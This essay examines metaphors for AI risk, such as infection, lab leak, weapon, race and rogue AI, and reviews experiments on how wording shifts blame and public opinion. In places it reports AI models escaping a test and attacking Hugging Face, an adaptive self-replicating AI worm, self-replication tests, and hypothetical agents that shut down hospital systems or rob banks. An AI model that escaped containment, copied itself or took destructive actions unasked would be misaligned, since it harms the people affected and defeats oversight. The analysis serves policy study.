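A second kind of comparison describes falsehood as an infection. The best-known example is about health rumours rather than AI. In early 2020, the World Health Organization warned of an "infodemic" of claims about COVID-19. The corresponding remedy is "inoculation", an idea the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that people who meet a weak version of a misleading argument, along with a rebuttal, will resist a stronger version later. To apply this to AI, a teacher might show pupils a faked video and explain how the forger made it, before they come across one during an election.

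Trials of short videos and games based on this principle have generally found that people get better at recognising manipulation, though the improvement is often modest and tends to fade. These results support the training, but they don't show that falsehood spreads like a virus, because the lessons could work either way. The comparison fits rumours fairly well, since people pass false stories on to each other, but it fits less well when a chatbot gives a million users the same wrong answer, because none of them caught it from another user. That case is more like a contaminated water supply, which engineers clean at the source.

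Critics of generative AI have compared its harms to pollution. In *Hunting for AI metaphors*, Nerlich (2024) collected "knowledge pollution", contamination of the scientific literature and an oil spill into the information ecosystem, but no group of pandemic metaphors. These metaphors suggest different remedies. Inoculation makes readers responsible for protecting themselves, while an oil spill suggests that the company responsible should stop the leak and pay for the clean-up.

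The contagion metaphor is closest to literal for software that copies itself. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Their worm runs an AI model on the computers it takes over, and the model works out a separate attack for each new target. It spread across a test network of Windows, Linux and smaller connected devices. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) calls it a "virus", and Guan and colleagues also use the language of infection and parasites. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) notes that they kept it in an isolated virtual environment.

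The comparison works well for computer worms but has limits, and a standard epidemic calculation shows both. If each case infects R₀ others when everyone is vulnerable, and a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R = R₀ × (1 − p) others on average. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Suppose each computer infected by a worm infects three more, so one infection leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If a software fix protects 70% of computers, R falls to 0.9 and the worm dies out, so the fix helps even people who never installed it.

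An ordinary worm that exploits one flaw fits this calculation well. But a worm that adapts to each target may find another way into computers that have the fix. If it does so on half of those computers, only 35% are immune, R is 1.95, and the number of new infections almost doubles at each step. The figures are invented, but they show why vaccinating computers against one flaw at a time could fail. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the research, told Mogensen that AI can also help defenders repair such flaws.

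Guan and colleagues also point out that AI companies can't stop such a worm by refusing its requests, because the worm runs a model that anyone can download. This is a reason to rely more on public health defences, such as early detection and general resilience, than on controls at the companies.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a worm that somebody releases from a model that decides to spread. It reports that models have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, typically when something specific in the situation prompted them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that their measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts. The ability continues to spread to smaller systems. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves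 in small devices* (2026), Anthropic said in October that small models might be only months from being able to replicate on small devices, and that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down".

### A natural outbreak or a laboratory leak

A natural outbreak has no author. Governments can't license a bat or fine a virus, so they concentrate on preparing people for the disease.

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, applied this version to jobs. Shumer asked readers to remember February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper still seemed eccentric, and suggested that AI was at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". The essay advised individuals to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day, save money and be careful about new debt. Shumer also wrote that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies were shaping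 the future, but did not call for rules on what they build. Readers who thought of AI as a virus already on its way would see little point in such rules.

When an AI incident is compared to a lab leak, people can ask what the institution behind it did wrong. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, called the Hugging Face attack one of AI's "lab leaks". He compared AI development to gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Borelli asks the government to make companies report incidents, to extend Trump's order on AI and cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally, and to prepare "speed limits" and "brakes" for AI development, along with an agreement with China.

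The Hugging Face attack would lead to different proposals depending on whether it is compared to an outbreak or a leak. If it is treated as an outbreak, other companies should watch their networks, share the signs of an attack and keep backups. If it is treated as a leak, investigators should ask why the models could get out of the test, who approved the test and whether developers should need a licence to run such tests.

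Even people who accept the leak version of the comparison can disagree about how strict the rules should be. The White House had responded to fears about gain-of-function research by ordering an end to federal funding for it. Borelli considered an equally extreme approach to AI out of the question, but someone else who accepted the same comparison could call for a ban.

The comparison also appeals to people who disagree about virology. Borelli thinks virologists were reckless. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a virologist's satire, retells recent AI incidents as a series of virus leaks from "Lab 1" and "Lab 2", with the public asking ever more urgently for outside oversight. Rasmussen says that real virologists already work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. She has a professional interest in the argument, since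 warnings about AI and bioweapons can lead to tighter limits on biology, and Honigsbaum quotes her accusing AI companies of using those warnings to avoid scrutiny of their own products. But she and Borelli both conclude that AI developers shouldn't supervise themselves. Neither argument depends on COVID-19 having come from a laboratory, an origin Tabarrok calls plausible but unproven.

Rules for pathogen research are a closer precedent. *Catching bugs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the US Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens, and its Canadian equivalent. Both require a licence during research and development, but only for high-risk work. A similar AI law could cover a dangerous model while its developer was still testing it, as OpenAI was in July, and exempt most developers.

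IAPS also found weaknesses that would matter for AI. The American programme began largely as a response to terrorism with existing pathogens, and does little to anticipate new ones. Its checklists don't work for enhanced pathogens whose dangers are too uncertain to specify in advance. Canada assesses risk more flexibly, although IAPS warns that very high uncertainty can make formal assessment difficult too. Since developers are often surprised by what a new model can do, an AI licensing system would face this problem with nearly every major release.

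People can also cite laboratory history to support self-regulation. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on precautions for their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, later published the Asilomar AI principles. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) use the history of biotechnology to examine the limits of those principles, which they count among many sets of principles driven by the industry. People who want binding rules would therefore do better to cite the licensing of pathogens than the 1975 conference.

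Which version fits better depends partly on timing. While only the developer has a model, rules for that developer can prevent an accident. Once anyone can download the model, a licence can't bring back the copies, and preparation matters more. Tabarrok raises the same problem when he asks what will happen with AI that no large corporation controls.

None of the experiments on crime, climate, cancer or COVID-19 described AI as a pandemic. The closest match is the virus metaphor for crime, but it didn't describe the virus as coming from a laboratory. The COVID-19 experiments used war metaphors for a real disease. These results can't show whether calling AI an outbreak or a lab leak would change the rules people want for it.

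### Where AI differs from a disease

Companies build AI models on purpose and sell them for profit, and millions of people choose to use them, whereas people don't choose to catch a virus. Developers can also retrain a model or withdraw it from their own service, but no one can recall a virus and make its symptoms milder. The lab-leak version of the comparison leaves room for a maker but still treats release as an accident, while most AI models reach the public because a company decided to launch them.

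One of the main objections to Shumer's essay was that AI spreads differently from COVID. Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that COVID was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. That is true of AI that an employer buys, but an AI worm running on stolen computers can spread without anyone deciding to buy it.

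Coogan argued in *AI Is Not Covid* that AI's growth does not follow an epidemic's curve. An epidemic eventually slows because it runs out of people to infect, but growth in AI's power has no such limit. Coogan expected AI's effects on daily life to come in spurts, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust. Anyone could catch COVID-19, but AI threatens some jobs much more than others. A reader commenting on the essay called AI "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands or face to face have less to worry about.

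Many AI harms don't spread from person to person as a disease does. When a hiring program marks down older applicants, the number harmed depends on how many employers buy the program and how many people apply, so there is no reproduction number (R) for health officials to reduce. Officials could still use incident reports to discover the pattern, but the remedy would be to fix the program or compensate the applicants, not to quarantine anyone.

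Nerlich found a medical metaphor, the "untested vaccine", that avoids some of these problems. A vaccine has a manufacturer, buyers and possible benefits, and most people already expect regulators to test it before anyone sells it. The evidence that the metaphor persuades people is only an anecdote. Someone who had failed to explain the dangers of advanced AI to their mother described it as an untested vaccine injected into her house, car and health system, and the mother started writing letters to local politicians.

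### Learning from neglect

Defenders of the comparison can accept all these differences and still draw a lesson for AI from pandemics, which is that governments neglect rare disasters until one happens. Dan Hendrycks used pandemics this way in 2023, when he argued that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (Baum et al., 2022) compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, though it doesn't mention pandemics by name. It concludes that people may not act on a danger even when it is extremely severe. Incentives and cultural outlook also affect how people see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain. Asteroids are the paper's more hopeful example, because policymakers learned to take the danger seriously despite its "giggle factor".

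These lessons hold even if AI never spreads like a germ. But asteroids also illustrate the lesson about neglect, so it does not particularly support quarantine or any other policy borrowed from disease control. COVID-19 is a more persuasive example mainly because people remember it. False alarms are easier to forget, so memory is a poor guide to which warnings to believe. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Shumer's point that early warnings about COVID-19 sounded exaggerated therefore justifies examining warnings about AI, but not believing them.

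Baum and colleagues also found that efforts to reduce global risks often depend on support from people who stand to lose from those efforts. On this point, global warming is a better comparison than a pandemic. They note that powerful, profit-seeking corporations contribute to both warming and AI risks, and that the fossil fuel industry tried to play down the danger of warming. Few businesses want a virus to spread, but an AI company can lose customers and revenue if a regulator delays its next model.

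## Whom each metaphor holds responsible

Companies choose to build and sell AI, so when it does harm there is usually someone to hold responsible. But "responsible" can mean that someone caused the harm, deserves blame for it, or must prevent the next one. Suppose a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The driver caused the injury but may deserve no blame, and preventing the next accident may be up to the council that lets vans park outside a school. Courts also have to decide who pays, which can be someone else, such as an employer who did nothing wrong but whose employee was careless.

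A metaphor can influence all of these judgments by giving some people a part in the story and leaving others out.

### One incident told five ways

Suppose a hospital rents an AI agent from a software company to maintain its computers. An administrator types "Fix the slow booking system" and goes to lunch. The agent shuts the system down to move some old records and then can't restart it. For two days nobody can book an appointment, and some patients miss urgent scans. The company sold an agent that could shut down a hospital system without asking anyone, the hospital gave the agent permission to do so, and the administrator gave the agent a vague instruction.

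| Story | Who acts | Who gets the blame | Who drops out | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon misused | The administrator | The administrator | The company | Restrict who may use agents |
| An enemy attack | The AI agent | The AI agent | The company, the hospital and the administrator | Shut the agent down and strengthen defences |
| A casualty of the AI race | Rival companies or countries | The race itself | The manager who approved the release | A truce, or acceptance of some losses |
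| An outbreak | A fault that spreads | Nobody, or the hospital for having no backup | The company | Warn other hospitals and isolate the agent |
| A defective product | The company | The company | The hospital and the administrator | Recall, redesign and compensation |

The table is an analysis of what each story implies, not data about readers. None of the experiments described below compared the five stories.

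The weapon metaphor fits badly, because misusing a weapon usually means aiming it at someone, and the administrator wasn't aiming at anything. The attack metaphor gives the agent a hostile purpose that the facts don't support. The race and outbreak metaphors do little to identify who is to blame, but they can help with prevention. If the company cut its tests short because a competitor was about to launch, punishing it may not stop the next company from doing the same. If 300 other hospitals use the same agent, someone has to warn them, whoever was at fault.

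In the product story, responsibility falls first on the manufacturer, and the question is whether the agent was safe in ordinary use, including use by busy people who give vague instructions. But this story leaves out the hospital's decision to let a new agent control its bookings without a backup.

Lawyers already compare AI to products. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no American state has such a rule. Under strict liability, an injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

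Nguyen and colleagues also discuss treating an AI agent as an employee. This comparison makes the agent sound more human, but it doesn't excuse the company, because employers are generally responsible for what their employees do at work. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the 60% threshold at which state law could make the employer pay all the damages. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a company would gain nothing by blaming its agent.

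### Agent or instrument

Many critics fear that describing AI as if it were a person takes responsibility away from the people behind it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that people might shift responsibility from developers onto the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning with the example of people talking about a self-driving car's "poor judgment" after a crash. Neither passage tests the claim, but several experimenters have.

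They had some reason to expect an effect, because grammar can change how much people blame another person. In a 2011 experiment, people read about a Mrs. Smith who reached for a napkin at dinner. Some read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more for the damage. Other researchers later replicated the result.

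For *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) wrote two versions of a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. In the story, several people who followed the advice were hospitalized and one died. The first version described the model as an agent, meaning something that acts: it "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The second described it as an instrument that a company had created, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The final sample was 122 American students, of whom 57 read the agent version and 65 the instrument version. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and then rated their own experience with AI.

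Average responsibility ratings barely differed between the agent and instrument versions. They were 50 and 49 for the AI, 72 and 69 for the company, and 43 and 42 for the patients. But many students gave ratings of exactly 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages a poor summary, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model based on the order of the ratings. In that model, agent wording raised the AI's responsibility among students with little AI experience but not among those with more (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). If the wording had the same effect in both groups, a difference at least that large would occur about 3% of the time.

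Petersen and Almor's result for the company is harder to accept. They concluded that agent wording made everyone hold the company less responsible, especially the more experienced students. Yet the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher after the agent version. In their model, the effect of wording depends on experience, so no single figure for that effect applies to everyone. "More experienced" is also a relative term here, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or below. The two stories also differed in more than grammar, because only the agent version stated that there had been an error.

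In one experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 163 people read about harm done by an AI system, for example in distributing COVID-19 vaccines at a university. Half of them read a version that gave the AI a personality, describing it as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked coffee and had a dog. They put more fault on the AI than the others did, with an average of 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.4. But they didn't put less fault on the company, which they rated 6.0 on average, compared with 5.6 among the others.

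In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility after an AI showed violent videos to a small child. Giving the AI a personality raised its share from 6% to 10%, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. The company's drop was statistically significant only under the more lenient one-tailed test, which Joo used. Even if the drop is real, it may have occurred because the shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI had to come from someone else's share. Blaming the AI doesn't seem to reduce the company's blame when people can blame everyone as much as they like.

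In the largest test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans several pages to read about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read versions with human-like language, such as how models "think", and half read versions without it. Before and after reading, everyone ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility in short cases, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours. The evidence favoured no effect of the wording on any of the three rankings. However, the language described AI in general rather than the system that had done the harm, so the manipulation was weaker than Petersen and Almor's.

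Describing an AI as an agent can also make people hold its developer *more* responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) drew on the case of a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. The auction house said an algorithm had created it, but a Paris art collective had selected and printed it, using methods and probably code that other people had developed. Epstein and colleagues told one group of people that an AI artist had made a similar artwork, and told another that a human artist had made it using AI as a tool. In some versions the picture sold at auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

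People who read about an AI artist rather than a tool gave the AI more responsibility and the human artist less. They also gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and they divided the prize money or the fine in the same way. In the hospital incident, the administrator corresponds to the artist and the software company to the technologist. If the result carries over, calling the AI an agent would reduce the blame on the administrator but not on the company. Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that their AI artist also *behaved* more independently than the tool did, so the language may not explain the difference.

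### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a case much like the hospital's. A man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated cause and blame separately, each from 0 to 100. In the first study, of 50 people, the AI scored 80 for cause and 78 for blame, while the man scored 42 and 45.

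The ratings varied a great deal with the facts of the case. When Brown told the AI to break into the accounts, he scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 47, though people rated the AI higher, at 62, as a cause. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money and he chose to hack the bank. Brown then scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

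None of these stories mentioned the company that made the AI, and nobody asked participants about it. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped proper security tests, it received the most blame, 82, compared with 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown. Brown's blame had been 50 without the developer, and it fell even though he left the AI unsupervised in the new story while he bought groceries. The AI's blame did not fall significantly.

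These differences are much larger than any that wording alone produced. They suggest that a metaphor could protect a company most by leaving it out of the story, as the weapon, attack and outbreak versions of the hospital incident do. But this developer had plainly done something wrong, and people might have blamed a careful one much less. The ratings also concern only past events. None of the experiments on AI wording or blame described here measured who people think should prevent the next incident, which is the question that matters most for regulation.

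Blaming the AI causes a practical problem when a court has to divide the damages, because an AI system can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where an AI had done harm, such as deleting a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of those whose answers passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

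Three jurors who had given identical first answers about a leaked manuscript dealt with the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B divided everyone else's share by the 85% that was left, so a 10% share became about 12%. Juror C raised the victim's and the user's shares by much more than Juror B did and lowered the company's. If the loss were $100,000, most American states would let a victim with 10% of the fault recover up to $90,000, and one with 25% up to $75,000. In the few states that bar careless victims from any compensation, both would get nothing.

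Nguyen and colleagues say "blame leakage" occurs when the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user. They found some leakage in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). That figure includes juror B's answer, which makes sense only if the company should take over the AI's entire share. Under the stricter standard, which counts answers like juror C's but not juror B's, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Some of it may be people changing their minds, because the study had no comparison group that answered twice while still able to blame the AI.

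This is still the best evidence that treating an AI as a culprit can hurt its victims. But the experiment didn't vary how it described the AI, so it can't show that metaphors cause the problem. People also don't have to think of a machine as a person to blame it. Jurors who thought of the AI systems they use as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) found that people assigned responsibility and punishment to AI systems while mostly believing the systems were unaware of what they did.

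### Weapons and their makers

One objection to calling AI a weapon is that it moves blame from makers to users, as in the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." American law gives this objection some support. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

But people often blame those who make and supply weapons. In the 1930s, a US Senate committee spent two years investigating whether arms manufacturers, whom critics called "merchants of death", had helped draw the country into the First World War. The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines bans making or selling them as well as using them. In 2005, a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to 15 years in prison for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for mustard gas. Even the US law that shields gun makers from many lawsuits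 has exceptions, and in 2022 the insurers of the gun maker Remington agreed to pay $73 million to families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School.

How a weapon comparison affects blame depends on the weapon. A comparison with a hunting rifle, which has lawful uses, directs attention to the person who fired it. A comparison with mustard gas or a landmine directs attention to the maker, because many people think nobody should make those weapons. Most people who compare AI to weapons of mass destruction want limits on the companies that build it, and the comparison suits that purpose.

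Carro and Lagnado's results also count against the objection, although their study never called the AI a weapon. In the version where Brown deliberately used the AI to rob the bank, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway. Brown's blame score was 88 and the developer's was 78. The developer's score was about the same as in the version where Brown gave only a vague instruction, so Brown's deliberate misuse did not reduce the developer's blame much.

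Hou and colleagues came closest to testing the weapon comparison itself. They gave a separate group of 97 people articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which said that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Readers' rankings of the user's and developer's responsibility stayed about the same, while the result for the AI was unclear. This is only weak evidence that nuclear language leaves responsibility unchanged, because the comparison was a small part of several pages of warnings and readers ranked different cases before and after reading.

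Nuclear accident law instead holds the plant's operator responsible. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator must compensate people outside the plant who are harmed by an accident, even if the operator did nothing wrong. Victims know whom to sue, and the operator has to carry insurance. But the conventions generally protect the company that built the reactor from liability, partly because manufacturers would not otherwise have supplied reactors.

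Applying this law to AI therefore requires deciding who the operator is. If it is the company that runs the model in its own data centre, that company pays, and it is often also the developer. If it is the hospital that put the agent to work, the hospital pays and the developer may owe nothing. The nuclear comparison could then produce the result that critics of weapon language fear, even though the rules it borrows were written for reactors rather than bombs.

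### Races and excuses

A different worry is that race language makes companies look as if they have no choice. If companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, it can seem unfair to blame any of them for racing. A company that releases an unsafe agent can then say that a competitor would have released one anyway.

Courts have long been sceptical of this kind of excuse. In 1932, an American appeals court heard a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies provided radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, the hospital's software company couldn't defend itself by showing that its competitors' agents also shut systems down without asking.

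Ordinary people may be just as sceptical. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer at 78 out of 100 after reading that it had released its AI out of a "desire to outpace competitors". The race didn't excuse the developer, though it might have reduced the blame a little. Nobody can tell without a version of the story that gave the developer another motive. A company that claimed to be racing China on behalf of the country might also get more sympathy than this one, which was competing for customers.

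Competition also excuses less than it seems to. It could explain why the software company launched in June instead of September, but not why the agent had no step for asking permission. Companies also choose to compete, and their leaders are among those who describe the competition as a race.

Still, critics of race language can make the opposite mistake if they assume that blaming a company is enough. If a company delays its agent by six months for more testing, the hospitals may buy a less tested one from a competitor. If so, a company still deserves blame for what it releases, but preventing the next incident is mainly up to a regulator that can make every company run the same tests. Race language is useful for explaining why blame alone won't change much, although it is misleading when a company uses it to avoid blame.

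### "Takeover" and "rogue AI"

"Takeover" usually refers to a coup or the purchase of a company, and "rogue" to an elephant that has left its herd or an employee who breaks the rules. Applied to AI, both words make the system itself the enemy. The sentence "A rogue AI disabled the hospital's bookings" doesn't mention the developer and has no obvious place to do so.

At a workshop described in AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025), Tania Duarte of the project Better Images of AI argued that images like the Terminator mislead people about what AI can do and remove responsibility from its makers. Companies do sometimes try to shift responsibility to their systems. In 2024, Air Canada denied liability for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. A Canadian tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, rejected that claim and ordered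 the airline to compensate the customer.

Some systems do act against instructions, and this is the best reply to the critics. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, writing that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face would have been misleading, because it suggests someone ordered the attack. "OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face" is accurate and still names the developer. The hospital's agent, by contrast, was given vague instructions and carried them out badly. "Rogue" would fit it only if someone had told it to leave the booking system running and it had shut the system down anyway.

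Calling something rogue also doesn't have to excuse whoever was in charge of it. In 2008, Société Générale revealed that unauthorised bets by its trader Jérôme Kerviel had cost it nearly €5 billion. Newspapers called Kerviel a rogue trader, and a French court later sent him to prison, but the banking regulator also fined the bank €4 million for weak controls. If an AI system defies its instructions, people can ask its developer, as they asked the bank, who was watching it and why it could do so much damage before anyone noticed.

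Carro and Lagnado also wrote a version of the bank story that resembles a takeover. In it, Brown only tells the AI about his political ambitions, and the AI begins to seek power and robs the bank to increase its own influence. Giving the AI this sinister aim barely changed the blame. The AI's was 73 and Brown's was 49, almost exactly the same as when the AI had chosen a criminal way to carry out his request. This version did not include a developer, so it doesn't show whether people would blame a company less if the AI it built sought power.

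An actual takeover would make blame and compensation largely irrelevant, because there might be no court left to decide them. Only prevention would matter, and it would have to come from the people who build, test and license the systems. Someone who takes the word "takeover" seriously therefore has more reason than most to ask what developers are doing now.

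## How the public responds to these messages about AI

Voters can press governments to make AI developers test their systems, so it matters what voters conclude when they hear AI described as a race or a catastrophe. Few experiments have tested this directly. Polls about AI are much more common, but their results depend a good deal on the answer choices offered.

### Telling people about an arms race

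The closest test comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans that the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019). Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more, and each of the other three groups read one further message:

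- The nationalist message said that America should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked government memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The risk message warned that the two countries might rush out military systems they couldn't control, leading to a rapid escalation with cyber and nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning word for word, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that with proper management researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

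Everyone then answered two questions, on whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse, and on whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The answers are in the survey's *Appendix B*.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
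| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only one difference from the control group was statistically significant. In the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe report that the risk message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The 27% refers to the drop in the average answer, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%. The effect is about 0.16 standard deviations, which is small and close to the average for metaphors in persuasion experiments.

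Even this effect is uncertain, because testing three messages on two questions makes six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The experiment also can't show how the phrase "arms race" affects people's answers, because all four groups read it and both questions repeated it. If the phrase makes people more hawkish, it would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. A test of the metaphor would need another group to read about "competition" instead.

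The result is also hard to interpret because the messages quoted different people. The risk and common-humanity messages differed only in their quotations, the first from Musk and the second from Hawking, but only the risk message changed opinions. Musk's mention of a world war may have persuaded people, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have softened his warning. People may also have trusted one man more than the other on AI.

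The nationalist message contained a nuclear comparison, mentioning "America's success in the competition for nuclear weapons" and saying that China was on a path to getting there first. Its readers were no more willing to invest in military AI than the control group. This counts against the idea that a nuclear comparison easily makes the public hawkish, although the control group had already read about an arms race.

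Most people didn't treat military investment in AI and cooperation with China as alternatives. In *Appendix C*, the correlation between support for the two was −0.05, so people who wanted more investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. After the risk message, the correlation was still weak, at −0.12. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race need to explain that military investment can make cooperation less likely.

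### Pandora's box and the fear of distraction

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues tested a different metaphor of danger with a nationally representative online survey. Some people read text that presented AI as a "Pandora's box", and others read about it as "social progress". Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. Everyone gave an opinion on developing, funding and banning AI.

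People who read the "social progress" text supported AI more than those who read the "Pandora's box" text, but the metaphor may not explain the difference. Pandora's box implies harm that nobody can undo, while "social progress" is a fairly literal promise of benefits. Hopeful and gloomy texts without any metaphor might have produced as large a difference.

The pictures had no effect on their own, though they did change the effect of the text. Critics who object to Terminator images in articles about AI may therefore be overestimating what a picture does by itself. But the experiment measured only support for the technology, so it did not test the critics' complaint that such images mislead people about what AI can do and who is responsible for it.

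A more common complaint is that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms. People were also much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

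*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions are distracted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The distinction is reasonable because a person answering a survey can be very worried about many harms at once, while a parliamentary committee has time for a limited number of hearings.

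People who are asked about one problem at a time don't have to choose between them, and Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey rated all 13 AI problems about equally important. On a scale from 0 to 3, managing bias in hiring scored 2.54 and preventing a US–China AI arms race scored 2.52. The other 11 problems, from data privacy to the failure of critical AI systems, scored between 2.47 and 2.62.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from those harms. The paper suggests that the success of ChatGPT could explain the investment and that the investment then made people worry about extinction. It concedes that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present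 harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent. Survey experiments can't settle that question. Answering it would require a study of how legislators, journalists and funders spent their time and money before and after warnings of extinction became common.

### Human decisions, echoes and a real incident

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social problems, has tested alternatives to talk of catastrophe, looking for messages that would help people see bias in AI and the human choices behind it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or saw no message, then answered questions.

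Two of the messages explained that people choose the data, design and test the system, and interpret its results, and one added that these people's biases end up in the results. Compared with people who read nothing, readers agreed less with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% for one message and 6.2% for the other. Only one of these reductions was statistically significant. The experiment divided 3,379 people among 14 messages and a control group, or about 225 people per group, which is too few to detect small effects reliably.

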